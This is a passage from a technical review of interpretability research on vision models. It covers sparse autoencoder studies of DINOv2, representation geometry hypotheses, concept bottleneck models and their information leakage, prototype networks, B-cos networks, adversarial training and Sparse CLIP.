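*Into the Rabbit Hull* provides the most detailed evidence from vision. Fel and colleagues started from the linear representation hypothesis and looked for where DINOv2 departs from it. They trained an archetypal SAE on 1.4 million ImageNet images. Each image gives 261 vectors: 256 for patches, one for the class token, and four "registers", which are extra vectors that belong to no patch. The SAE had 32,000 directions, with about eight active per vector, and explained over 88% of the variance.

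They then asked which features different tasks use. If $a \approx \sum_i z_i d_i$, a linear classifier with weights $w$ computes

$$w \cdot a \approx \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i),$$

so the average of $z_i (w \cdot d_i)$ measures how much feature $i$ contributes. Classifying ImageNet images drew on a wide range of features, while outlining objects and estimating depth used narrower groups. The 50 most important features for outlining all followed the edges of objects. By blurring, warping and filtering the images, Fel and colleagues sorted many of the depth features into three families, which respond to perspective lines, shadows and changes in fine texture. Hundreds of features were active only on the registers, and the ones they show respond to properties of the whole picture, such as motion blur or lighting.

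In classification, one of the three most important features for several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, was active everywhere in the image except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features. They disappear when the animal is removed, so they are not background detectors. Masking random parts of the image thousands of times confirmed that their activity depends mainly on the animal. Attention makes this possible by carrying information from the animal's patches to the others. A heatmap of such a feature could convince someone that the classifier relies on grass when it relies on the rabbit, and a captioning method that hides inactive patches would hide the rabbit.

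### Departures from the linear hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis requires sparse codes and nearly perpendicular directions. The code is partly dense, because three of the 32,000 features were active across the whole data set. These three encode whether a patch is at the left, right or bottom of the image. The sparsity of the other features is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it looks, because Fel and colleagues set the number of active features themselves.

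To test the SAE's directions, they computed 32,000 other directions that were as close to perpendicular as they could make them. No two of these had a cosine above 0.066 in absolute value. The SAE's directions were much more aligned than these, and more aligned than random ones. Some pairs, such as those for white and black shirts, pointed in almost opposite directions.

The opposite pairs are not surprising, since the entries of an SAE's code cannot be negative, so the SAE needs two directions to cover both ends of one axis. Some of the other alignment may come from the method. An SAE places more directions where activations vary most, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge. The archetypal design also ties its directions to averages of real vectors, which may be aligned. The hypothesis clearly does not describe this dictionary, but that is only indirect evidence about DINOv2.

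Other evidence comes directly from the patch vectors, without an SAE. Within one image, these vectors vary smoothly and mostly along a few dimensions, and the changes often follow the outlines of objects. The pattern remained after Fel and colleagues removed the part of each vector that encodes position, so position alone does not explain it. They suspect that patches lie between a limited number of landmarks, although a few features of varying strength could also produce smooth changes.

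### Patches as sums of mixtures

Their alternative is the Minkowski representation hypothesis, named after the operation of adding every point of one shape to every point of another. It divides a dictionary into groups, such as animals, colours and positions. Each group contains archetypes, which are points that stand for typical or extreme examples. A patch vector is then

$$a = \sum_{g \in S} \sum_j z_{gj}\, p_{gj}, \qquad z_{gj} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j z_{gj} = 1 ,$$

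where $S$ is a small set of active groups and $p_{gj}$ is archetype $j$ of group $g$. Within each active group, the weights add up to 1.

Suppose that the animal archetypes are rabbit $(4,0)$ and fox $(0,4)$, and the colour archetypes are brown $(1,1)$ and white $(-1,-1)$. For a patch that is mostly rabbit and mostly brown, the mixtures might be

$$0.75\,(4,0) + 0.25\,(0,4) = (3,1), \qquad 0.9\,(1,1) + 0.1\,(-1,-1) = (0.8, 0.8),$$

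giving a patch vector of $(3.8, 1.8)$. If "rabbit" were a direction, its strength could grow without limit. Here its weight cannot exceed 1, and raising it means lowering the weight of "fox". The most rabbit-like brown patch is at $(5,1)$. Moving further from fox to rabbit, for example to $(7,-1)$, leads to a point that no mixture can produce. This could explain why steering a feature too strongly often stops working.

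Attention produces such sums. Its weights are positive and add to 1, so each head outputs a mixture of value vectors. If one head gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to patches with value vectors $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$, it outputs $(3,1)$. A second head can mix the colours in the same way, and the layer adds the two results. Fel and colleagues prove that the output of multi-head attention always has this form.

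The proof does not fully establish the hypothesis, however. The hypothesis requires archetypes that many images share, but the value vectors come from the patches of the image being processed, so they change from image to image. The network also adds the attention output to the existing patch vector and passes the result through an MLP, which can distort the shape. DINOv2's training is a separate reason to expect landmarks, because it compares images with a large set of learned prototypes.

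### Tests of the mixture hypothesis

In one of three preliminary tests, Fel and colleagues moved in a straight line from one patch vector to another and soon left the area where real vectors lie, while paths that went from neighbour to neighbour stayed close to it. They see this as support for the hypothesis, but paths through real vectors will stay near real vectors whatever the overall shape is. The straight-line result is a problem for the simplest version of the hypothesis, because if two patches use the same groups, every point between them is also a valid sum of mixtures. The hypothesis can still explain the result if the patches use different groups, or if real patches fill only part of the permitted region.

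In another test, they rebuilt the patches of each image as mixtures from a single group of archetypes. About ten archetypes per image were enough to get a lower reconstruction error than the SAE. This confirms that one image's patches occupy a simple region, but the comparison favours the archetypes, which could adapt to each image while the SAE used one dictionary for all of them. The archetypes also formed clusters that tended to be active together, as the hypothesis predicts, whereas the SAE's features had shown no clear clusters.

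Fel and colleagues say these results are compatible with the hypothesis but do not prove it. They did not fit several groups at once, check whether groups correspond to categories such as animals and colours, or test whether steering towards an archetype works better than steering along a direction.

Finding the groups would be difficult even if the hypothesis were true, because the same region can be a sum of different shapes. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of two triangles and also the sum of three line segments. Vectors that fill a hexagon could therefore come from two groups of three archetypes or three groups of two. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and activations from earlier layers to choose between such decompositions.

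### Why SAEs cut curves into pieces

Continuous variables are a problem for methods that assign one direction to each concept, even without archetypes. As an object makes a full turn, its activation vector traces a closed loop because it has to end where it started. In the simplest case, the loop is a circle in a plane, and three directions are enough to rebuild every point on it with a non-negative code.

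The L1 penalty nevertheless rewards an SAE for using more. Suppose that $n$ directions are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and the code rebuilds each point exactly from its two nearest directions. The average sum of the active entries is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n} .$$

| Directions | Average L1 penalty, before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1.01 |

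More directions lower the penalty without improving the reconstruction, and each feature then covers a shorter arc. (An SAE's one-step encoder can only approximate this ideal code.) In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) observed this effect in ReLU SAEs trained on points from a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as they added features and levelled off only after dozens. InceptionV1's curve detectors divide up a circle in a similar way, with each tuned to its own orientation.

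Many features that each cover a short arc are harder to interpret than one angle. They could also leave fewer features for other concepts, because an SAE may lower its loss more by dividing a common curve further than by learning a rare concept. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single common curve took up so many of a dictionary's 100 million features that the dictionary captured only 3 million concepts. However, when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, real SAEs did not divide the shape and their loss levelled off early. It is not known which case is closer to the curves in trained networks.

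*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concept manifolds in more detail, mainly in the language model Llama 3.1-8B. A concept manifold is a curved, low-dimensional set of activation vectors that represents the values of a continuous concept. In Llama, the days of the week form a loop, and colours lie on a curved surface. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the arrangement affects its output.

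An SAE captures a manifold compactly if a small, fixed group of features can rebuild all of it. It shatters the manifold if separate features cover separate parts. Dilution is an intermediate case in which many features with overlapping coverage represent the manifold together. To see when each occurs, Bhalla and colleagues mixed 48 artificial manifolds, such as circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space. TopK SAEs captured them best with about four active features. Using fewer active features led to shattering, and using more led to dilution.

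In all five sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs examined, rebuilding one of Llama's manifolds took many more features than the manifold had dimensions. On the manifold for calendar years, some features responded to a particular final digit, and so were active for every tenth year, while others responded to the decade. A person looking at any single feature would not see that the model places years along a continuous curve.

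Bhalla and colleagues try to reassemble the pieces from the features' activity. With $s_i = 1$ if feature $i$ is active and $-1$ if not, they fit a model of the probability $p(s)$ of each pattern of activity:

$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i b_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j .$$

The terms $b_i$ account for how often each feature is active. $J_{ij}$ is positive for features that tend to be active together and negative for those that exclude each other, as features for neighbouring arcs may do. Grouping features with strong links, whether positive or negative, recovered the manifolds for temperature and colour and revealed an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. In a test on only three manifolds with three features each, comparing the features' directions did not recover the known groups. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping features by their links a workaround,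 because features that respond to several things make the links less clear.

They also suggest that SAEs trained from different seeds learn different features because a curve can be divided in many equally good ways. This is plausible, but it does not seem to explain most of the failures Li found in DINOv2, because combining features from the other SAE fixed few of them.

### Hierarchies and matching pursuit

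Concepts can also form a hierarchy, as "owl" and "bird" do. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, consider an arrangement in which directions at different levels are perpendicular but directions at the same level may overlap. Ordinary SAEs handle this badly, partly because they compute all the entries of a code at once. Costa and colleagues therefore built an SAE around matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses features one at a time:

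1. Set the residual $r$ equal to the activation vector $x$.
2. Find the direction that has the largest dot product with $r$, and use that dot product as its entry in the code.
3. Subtract this amount of the direction from $r$.
4. Return to step 2 until the code has enough features or the residual is small enough.

Suppose $x = (4,1)$ and the dictionary contains "bird" $(1,0)$, "bat" $(0.8,0.6)$ and "owl face" $(0,1)$. The dot products with $x$ are 4, 3.8 and 1. An encoder that kept the two largest would select "bird" and "bat". Matching pursuit selects "bird" and subtracts its contribution, leaving $(0,1)$. The dot products with this residual are 0, 0.6 and 1, so it selects "owl face" next. A trained one-step encoder can reduce such errors by using weights that differ from the dictionary's directions, but it cannot recompute the dot products after subtracting "bird".

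To test the method, Costa and colleagues planted 20 concepts in a tree with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs pulled the children's directions towards their parents, which is a form of absorption. Matryoshka SAEs kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between siblings. Matching pursuit recovered both the levels and the sibling relations, until the siblings' directions became too similar.

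On SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and an ordinary vision transformer, matching pursuit explained more variance than the other designs for the same number of active features. Running it for more steps after training cannot make its reconstruction worse, whereas a TopK SAE's reconstruction can get worse when the number of active features changes. When trained on CLIP's vectors for both photographs and captions, standard SAEs mostly learned features that responded to only one of the two, while matching pursuit found many that responded to both.

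Better reconstruction alone is weak evidence, as the tests with planted features showed. The shared image and text features are more informative, but Costa and colleagues did not test whether people find them easier to interpret. They present the method as suited to hierarchies, not as a generally better SAE. An early mistake can affect the rest of the code because each choice is final.

### Each design favours certain shapes

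*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every SAE design is biased towards concepts with a particular geometry. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. TopK separates concepts by angle and gives each concept the same number of active features, however many dimensions the concept needs.

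Hindupur and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial clusters. When a flat boundary could not separate a cluster from the others, no ReLU or JumpReLU feature had an F1 score above about 0.5 for that cluster. In another test, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when the number of active features exceeded the cluster's dimension, so no small number of active features suited all five.

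Information may still be present when single features score poorly. Zhang and colleagues prove that several ReLU features together can isolate a finite cluster if no other points lie inside its convex hull. For example, four flat boundaries can enclose a cluster that no single flat boundary can separate from the other points.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE to handle both problems. It measures the squared distance from an activation vector to each of a set of learned points and turns the distances into a code:

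$$z = \mathrm{sparsemax}\big(-\lambda \lVert x - w_1 \rVert^2,\; -\lambda \lVert x - w_2 \rVert^2,\; \dots\big).$$

Sparsemax produces non-negative weights that add up to 1 and assigns zero to points that are relatively far away. With $\lambda = 1$ and squared distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 3, the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Each reconstruction is therefore a mixture of dictionary entries, as in the Minkowski hypothesis with a single group.

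SpaDE isolated the difficult artificial cluster perfectly. Its best features also matched ten ImageNet classes in DINOv2's vectors more closely than the other designs' best features did. A few classes, such as "French horn", had perfect scores. But each of these images belongs to only one class, which suits a method designed to find separate clusters. Photographs usually contain many concepts, and Hindupur and colleagues leave overlapping concepts to future work. They also warn that SpaDE can divide a concept into special cases.

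### The case for a linear arrangement

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) give the strongest theoretical defence of linear structure. They ask what a network's vectors must look like for a linear classifier to recognise familiar concepts in new combinations, such as a person lying on a cat after training on cats lying on people. They require that a classifier trained on any permitted sample of combinations labels all the others correctly and assigns the same probabilities whichever sample it was trained on.

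For concepts with two values and standard training, Uselis and colleagues prove that each image's vector must be a sum with one contribution per concept. Changes in different concepts must also be perpendicular. The vector for a blue circle, for example, is then

$$\text{blue square} + \text{red circle} - \text{red square},$$

which is the same arithmetic that produced smiling men in the image generator. The saving is large. With six concepts of ten values each, 60 contributions would describe a million combinations.

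Real networks only partly fit this description. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models on three sets of images with known concepts. Sums of separate contributions explained about 40 to 60% of the variance in the parts of the vectors that linear classifiers used, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. Directions of change for different concepts had an average cosine of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Models that fitted the sum better were also more accurate on unseen combinations, although a generally better model might improve on both measures without one causing the other. Also, no real classifier will exactly meet the requirement of identical probabilities.

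The theorem constrains how different concepts combine but not how the values of one concept are arranged, so many curved concepts are compatible with it. In the tested networks, the values of continuous concepts fitted into at most four dimensions, often two. A circle of hues could therefore occupy its own plane, perpendicular to the directions for shape. The mixtures that Fel and colleagues describe would also be compatible with the theorem if each group had its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. In either case, a linear classifier could read the concept from a few coordinates, but moving along a single direction would eventually leave the circle or the region of valid mixtures.

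## Networks designed to have interpretable features

Probes and SAEs work with whatever features training has produced. Researchers can instead constrain a network so that its predictions depend on features people can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for this approach in fields such as medicine and criminal justice. Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful to it, and that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Images are a hard test of that claim because it is much less clear what an interpretable image classifier would be.

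### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model works in two steps. A network $g$ predicts a list of named concepts from the image, and a second, usually much simpler model $f$ predicts the label from that list alone, so that $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried this on 36,369 knee x-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. For the x-rays, the label is the severity of arthritis, and the ten concepts, such as bone spurs, are ones that radiologists use to assign it. For the birds, the label is one of 200 species and the concepts are 112 attributes, such as wing colour. They compared three ways of training:

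- **Independent:** $g$ learns to predict the true concepts, and $f$ learns to predict the label from the true concepts.
- **Sequential:** $g$ learns in the same way, and $f$ then learns from $g$'s predictions.
- **Joint:** both learn together, by minimising $L_y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda \sum_j L_j(g_j(x), c_j)$, where $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts $c_j$ matter compared with the label.

The x-ray errors in the table are root mean square errors on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

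| Model | X-ray severity | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probe) |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, but it reduced accuracy on the birds by 2 to 7 percentage points. In the last column, probes on the ordinary network made almost three times as many mistakes about the attributes as the bottleneck network did, which suggests that training with concepts works better than looking for them afterwards.

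A person can also correct a concept's score and see how the prediction changes. Suppose a classifier uses only two concepts and $f$ is a weighted sum of their scores. For a photograph of a goldfinch, $g$ outputs 0.9 for "yellow belly" but only 0.2 for "black wings", because the wings are in shadow.

| Species | Weight, yellow belly | Weight, black wings | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
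| goldfinch | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| yellow warbler | 3 | −1 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The model first predicts a yellow warbler. When a birdwatcher changes "black wings" to 1, the prediction becomes goldfinch, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two concepts per x-ray reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. For the bird images, a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. The simulated expert never made a mistake, so real corrections would probably help less.

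Bottlenecks can also make a network rely less on backgrounds. In another test, Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, and the bottleneck models misclassified 48 to 50%. Many species share each attribute, so an attribute appears against many backgrounds during training and is less closely tied to any one.

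### How concept scores leak information

Concept scores are usually decimals, even when the concept is either present or absent, and the extra precision can carry other information. Suppose two species both have striped wings, and joint training produces a score of 0.91 for one and 0.97 for the other. Both scores correctly indicate stripes, but $f$ can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", because the team helps it predict "male".

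Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, exposed leakage by giving x-ray models only one concept. A model that predicted severity from the true value of that concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Joint models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, so their concept scores must have contained information about severity beyond the concept. The errors of independent and sequential models were much closer to those of the model that used true values.

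Leakage undermines corrections, because changing a score that also encodes the species or the severity changes more than the named concept. When Koh and colleagues gave the concepts very little weight in joint training on the x-rays, replacing the scores with their true values slightly increased the error. High accuracy does not rule out this problem. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that predicted every concept and label correctly on a version of Shapes3D but responded very differently to corrections.

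Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing the mutual information between concepts and labels. A predicted concept $\hat{c}_i$ leaks if it carries more information about the label than the true concept does:

$$I(\hat{c}_i; y) > I(c_i; y).$$

A related score measures whether predicted concepts reveal too much about each other. The paper also identifies two causes of leakage besides low weight on the concepts and the use of scores that can hold more than a yes or no. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear $f$ for a task that needs a nonlinear one increased it in 7 of 9. In the paper's example of an incomplete list, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, but its concepts don't include whether the cancer has spread. Treatment depends on this too, so the model may encode evidence of spread in its score for how aggressive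 the tumour looks.

### Remedies for leakage

The simplest remedy is a hard bottleneck, in which $f$ learns from the true concepts and receives only a 0 or 1 for each. Parisini and colleagues found leakage scores close to zero for such models. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) says that binary concepts can still leak, though less. This is plausible if $g$ also learns from the label, because $g$ can then flip some concepts to signal a class. Independent training does not reward this.

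A hard bottleneck's accuracy is limited by its list of concepts. In tests by Parisini and colleagues, a classifier given the complete set of true attributes identified every bird species, but its accuracy fell to 83.6% when they removed a large share of the attributes. That is roughly the highest accuracy a model without leakage could reach with the shorter list.

Other designs accept leakage in exchange for accuracy. A concept embedding model learns two vectors for each concept, one for its presence and one for its absence, and passes $f$ a mixture weighted by the predicted probability $p$:

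$$p\,c^{+} + (1-p)\,c^{-}.$$

Both vectors depend on the image, so they can encode far more information than the concept itself. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that these models may be less interpretable than ordinary bottlenecks. Some designs also give $f$ direct access to the image. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing this connection can greatly reduce accuracy.

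A low leakage score can also be misleading. In a small comparison in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the leakage score for labels was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM's score is low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, which also means that the concepts do not explain its predictions.

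*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly, by shuffling the concept labels between images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or its class, so a model that still classifies well must be getting its information some other way. The paper's proposed design, which models how concepts depend on each other, showed no sign of leakage in this test or a second one. LF-CBM, an earlier design that needs no human concept labels, leaked strongly.

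### Concepts from language models and SAEs

LF-CBM avoids the cost of human labels by asking a language model which concepts might be useful. The language model has not seen the images, however, so it can suggest concepts that are invisible or absent. For skin lesions, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found suggestions such as "warm to the touch" and "medical report". They take the concepts from an existing classifier instead:

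1. Train an SAE on the classifier's activation vectors.
2. Show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate a feature and ten that do not, and ask for a name that is not a class name.
3. Have GPT-4.1 mark whether the named concept is present in about 1,000 images.
4. Train a bottleneck layer to predict these marks from the classifier's activation vectors.
5. Train a sparse linear classifier to predict the class from the concept scores.

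The SAE's own features could serve as the bottleneck, but De Santis and colleagues treat each feature's name as a hypothesis, so step 4 trains a new score to match the name. Naming and marking cost about $0.16 per concept, or a little over $400 for the 2,648 concepts used on ImageNet.

For fairness, the comparison limits how many concepts each prediction uses. A concept's contribution to a class is its score times its weight, and the count is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions reach 95% of the total, ignoring signs. If the contributions are 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, the first three are enough. The table gives accuracy when this count averages five. VLG-CBM uses an object detector to mark concepts suggested by a language model, and DN-CBM uses SAE features from CLIP.

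| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| original classifier | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| De Santis and colleagues | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM (modified) | 69.1% | 64.6% | too costly |
| LF-CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| DN-CBM | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

In one example of a correction, the model had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" in a lesion and wrongly predicted basal cell carcinoma. Setting that concept to zero changed the prediction to the correct class.

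De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words and showed that some of the accuracy still comes from leakage. The original VLG-CBM marks a concept only on images of the classes for which the language model suggested it. With random words, it matched the original classifier on the birds using only one or two "concepts" per prediction, because learning such a word is almost the same as learning the class. The table therefore gives results for a modified version that marks every concept on images of all classes. The SAE-based model beat random words when it used three to five concepts per prediction, but its advantage largely disappeared at ten or more. Even with few words per prediction, random words gave accuracy far above chance.

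*Concepts from Representations* (2026) adds a filter to a similar method. A language model scores the named SAE features, and the filter drops those that are hard to see, do not help distinguish classes, or describe shortcuts such as the background. The remaining concepts may be easier to accept as reasons for a prediction. But if the original network relies on the background, the filtered model is a worse guide to how that network works.

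### Prototype networks

A prototype network explains a prediction by pointing to similar parts of training images, so it needs no named concepts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet. Its convolutional layers turn a photograph of a bird into a 7 by 7 grid of activation vectors. The network then compares each vector $z$ with learned vectors called prototypes, ten for each species. The score for prototype $p_j$ is

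$$s_j = \max_{z}\; \log \frac{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + \epsilon} ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps the score finite. The score rises as the closest position in the grid approaches the prototype. For a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the prototype for that species' head scored 3.95 and the one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow scored 1.45. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. A weighted sum of the scores gives the total for each species.

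Training moves at least one position in each image close to a prototype of the image's own species and keeps the image's positions far from the prototypes of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest activation vector from a training image of the same species, so a person can look at the part of the photograph it came from. A final step adjusts the weights and pushes those linking a prototype to any species but its own toward zero, which discourages explanations such as "it is a sparrow because it does not look like a woodpecker".

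On cropped bird photographs, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 2.9 percentage points to a loss of 3.5, depending on the convolutional network. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time, but left a person with up to 30 prototypes per species to look at.

ProtoPNet's explanation makes sense only if parts that are close in latent space also look alike to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, found two ways this fails. In the first, they altered small areas of a test image by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels, a change people could not see. ProtoPNet still classified the bird correctly, but it now matched a prototype of a head to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had given the head.

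The second failure can happen without an attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on images of 200 bird species, after heavily compressing the images of 100 of them as JPEGs. For compressed test images of those 100 species, the networks matched parts of the bird to sensible prototypes. The match scores dropped sharply for the uncompressed versions, although the two versions look almost the same to people. The compression artefacts evidently contributed to the match, but someone comparing two similar heads side by side would not know this. A hospital could have the same problem if its scans came from different machines.

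Mismatches also occur in other prototype networks. In an example reproduced in the review *This looks like what?* (2025), ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, gave similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to parts that may look dissimilar to people. ProtoPNet's usual display, which draws a rectangle around the active area, can hide such problems. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) show a prototype that is active on scattered patches of background, but the rectangle around those patches also contains part of the bird.

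### Constraints on units and axes

B-cos networks, which Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2022, change the calculation inside each unit. An ordinary unit with weights $w$ outputs $w \cdot x = \lVert w \rVert \lVert x \rVert \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the weights and the input. A B-cos unit has weights of length 1 and outputs

$$\lVert x \rVert\, |\cos\theta|^{B}\, \mathrm{sign}(\cos\theta).$$

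If two inputs of length 1 have cosines of 0.9 and 0.3 with a weight vector of length 1, an ordinary unit outputs 0.9 and 0.3. A B-cos unit with $B = 2$ outputs 0.81 and 0.09, so the better match produces nine times the output of the other instead of three times. Training therefore has to align the weights with patterns in the input for the unit to produce a large output.

The same output equals $(|\cos\theta|^{B-1} w) \cdot x$, a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input. For any given image, a stack of such units reduces to a single weighted sum of the pixels, which gives each pixel's exact contribution to the class score. Böhle and colleagues reported ImageNet accuracy similar to that of ordinary networks. But the weights change from image to image, and a map of important pixels does not identify a concept or guarantee that hidden units are monosemantic.

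In 2020, Chen, Bei and Rudin proposed concept whitening, which whitens a layer's activation vectors to make the coordinates uncorrelated, then rotates them so that example images of each chosen concept strongly activate one assigned coordinate. They reported little effect on accuracy. The method works less well for concepts that occur together. If two concepts have a correlation of 0.8 and two uncorrelated coordinates match them equally well, each coordinate can have a correlation of at most about 0.89 with its own concept.

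### Adversarial training

Adversarial training restricts which features a network can use without specifying any concepts. It minimises the loss on the worst small change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The network can no longer profit from non-robust features, so it has to rely more on visible patterns, such as the shape of an ear. This probably explains why feature visualisation produces less noise on networks trained this way.

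Adversarial training can reduce accuracy because the network gives up useful information. Suppose that a visible feature predicts the right class for 90% of images and an invisible pattern does so for 95%. With ordinary training, the classifier relies on the pattern and reaches 95%, but an adversary who can reverse the pattern can make it fail on almost every image. Adversarial training makes it rely on the visible feature instead, so it reaches 90% with or without an attack. Hoffmann and colleagues found that adversarial training made ProtoPNet's prototype matching more robust but reduced the network's accuracy. Adversarial training also selects features by how hard they are to change, so a robust feature may still respond to several unrelated things.

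### Sparse CLIP

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) build sparsity into CLIP's original training, whereas SAEs add it afterwards. At the last step of each encoder, they expand the output from 768 coordinates to 55,296 and apply a ReLU, so no coordinate can be negative. The matching loss stays the same. They trained the model on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, and on average about 365 coordinates (0.66%) were active.

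The ReLU encourages sparsity because the dot product of two non-negative vectors is zero only if they share no active coordinates. To make mismatched images and texts as dissimilar as possible, the network has to give them different active coordinates.

The ReLU also rules out some rotations that would leave CLIP's ordinary loss unchanged. For example, if the vectors for dogs and cats are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, rotating both by 45 degrees gives $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The dot products stay the same, but the second vector includes a negative number, which a ReLU cannot output.

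Qin and colleagues connect this to non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method that approximates a table $M$ as a product of two tables without negative entries:

$$M \approx UV^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0, \quad V \ge 0 .$$

For CLIP, $M$ would describe how strongly each image goes with each text, and the rows of $U$ and $V$ would be the image and text vectors. Each column adds a group of images and texts that belong together, such as pictures of dogs and captions about dogs, and no other column can subtract from it. Earlier work proved that a version of contrastive training with non-negative vectors is equivalent to this factorisation. CLIP uses a different form of the loss from the one in the proof, so the proof helps explain the result but does not guarantee it.

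In small trials, the ReLU reduced accuracy unless Qin and colleagues also expanded the output. An L1 penalty or TopK during training did worse than the ReLU, possibly because they made the vectors sparse before the network had learned much. The next table compares the large sparse model with a dense one.

| Test | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| average of six general image sets | 75.1% | 75.6% |
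| ImageNet alone | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| average of six fine-grained sets | 80.4% | 81.0% |
| finding the image for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% |
| finding the caption for an image | 62.7% | 59.9% |

The higher average on the general sets depends on one collection of difficult photographs, where accuracy rose from 67.8% to 71.9%. Without it, the sparse model's average would be about 0.2 percentage points lower than the dense one's. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse model concentrates on the main subject of an image, which is a disadvantage when captions mention several subjects. The larger output gives the image encoder 14% more parameters, and the researchers do not know how much of the performance is due to the extra parameters.

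Most features respond to both images and words, so the words that activate a feature can serve as its label. A "British" feature, for example, responds to British currency, buildings and food, and to the names of cities. Qin and colleagues contrast this with SAEs trained on CLIP, where most features respond only to images or only to words.

Their numerical comparison with SAEs is less convincing. They measure interpretability by the average similarity of the images that activate a feature. On ImageNet, the sparse model scored 0.549, compared with about 0.52 for two existing SAEs. However, the main SAE was trained on a smaller CLIP model with larger patches, so the difference may not be due to the method. The measure also resembles the monosemanticity score, whose average hardly distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. The accuracy comparison also involves different underlying models.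 Replacing the smaller model's vectors with the SAE's reconstructions lowered its average accuracy from 57.5% to 56.6%, but nobody has tested an SAE on the dense model that Qin and colleagues trained.

### Does interpretability have to cost accuracy?

Rudin's claim is strongest for data whose variables are already meaningful. Three rules about age, sex and past offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that takes more than 130 inputs and is used in US courts. For computer vision, Rudin makes the narrower claim that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Prototype networks are the main example.

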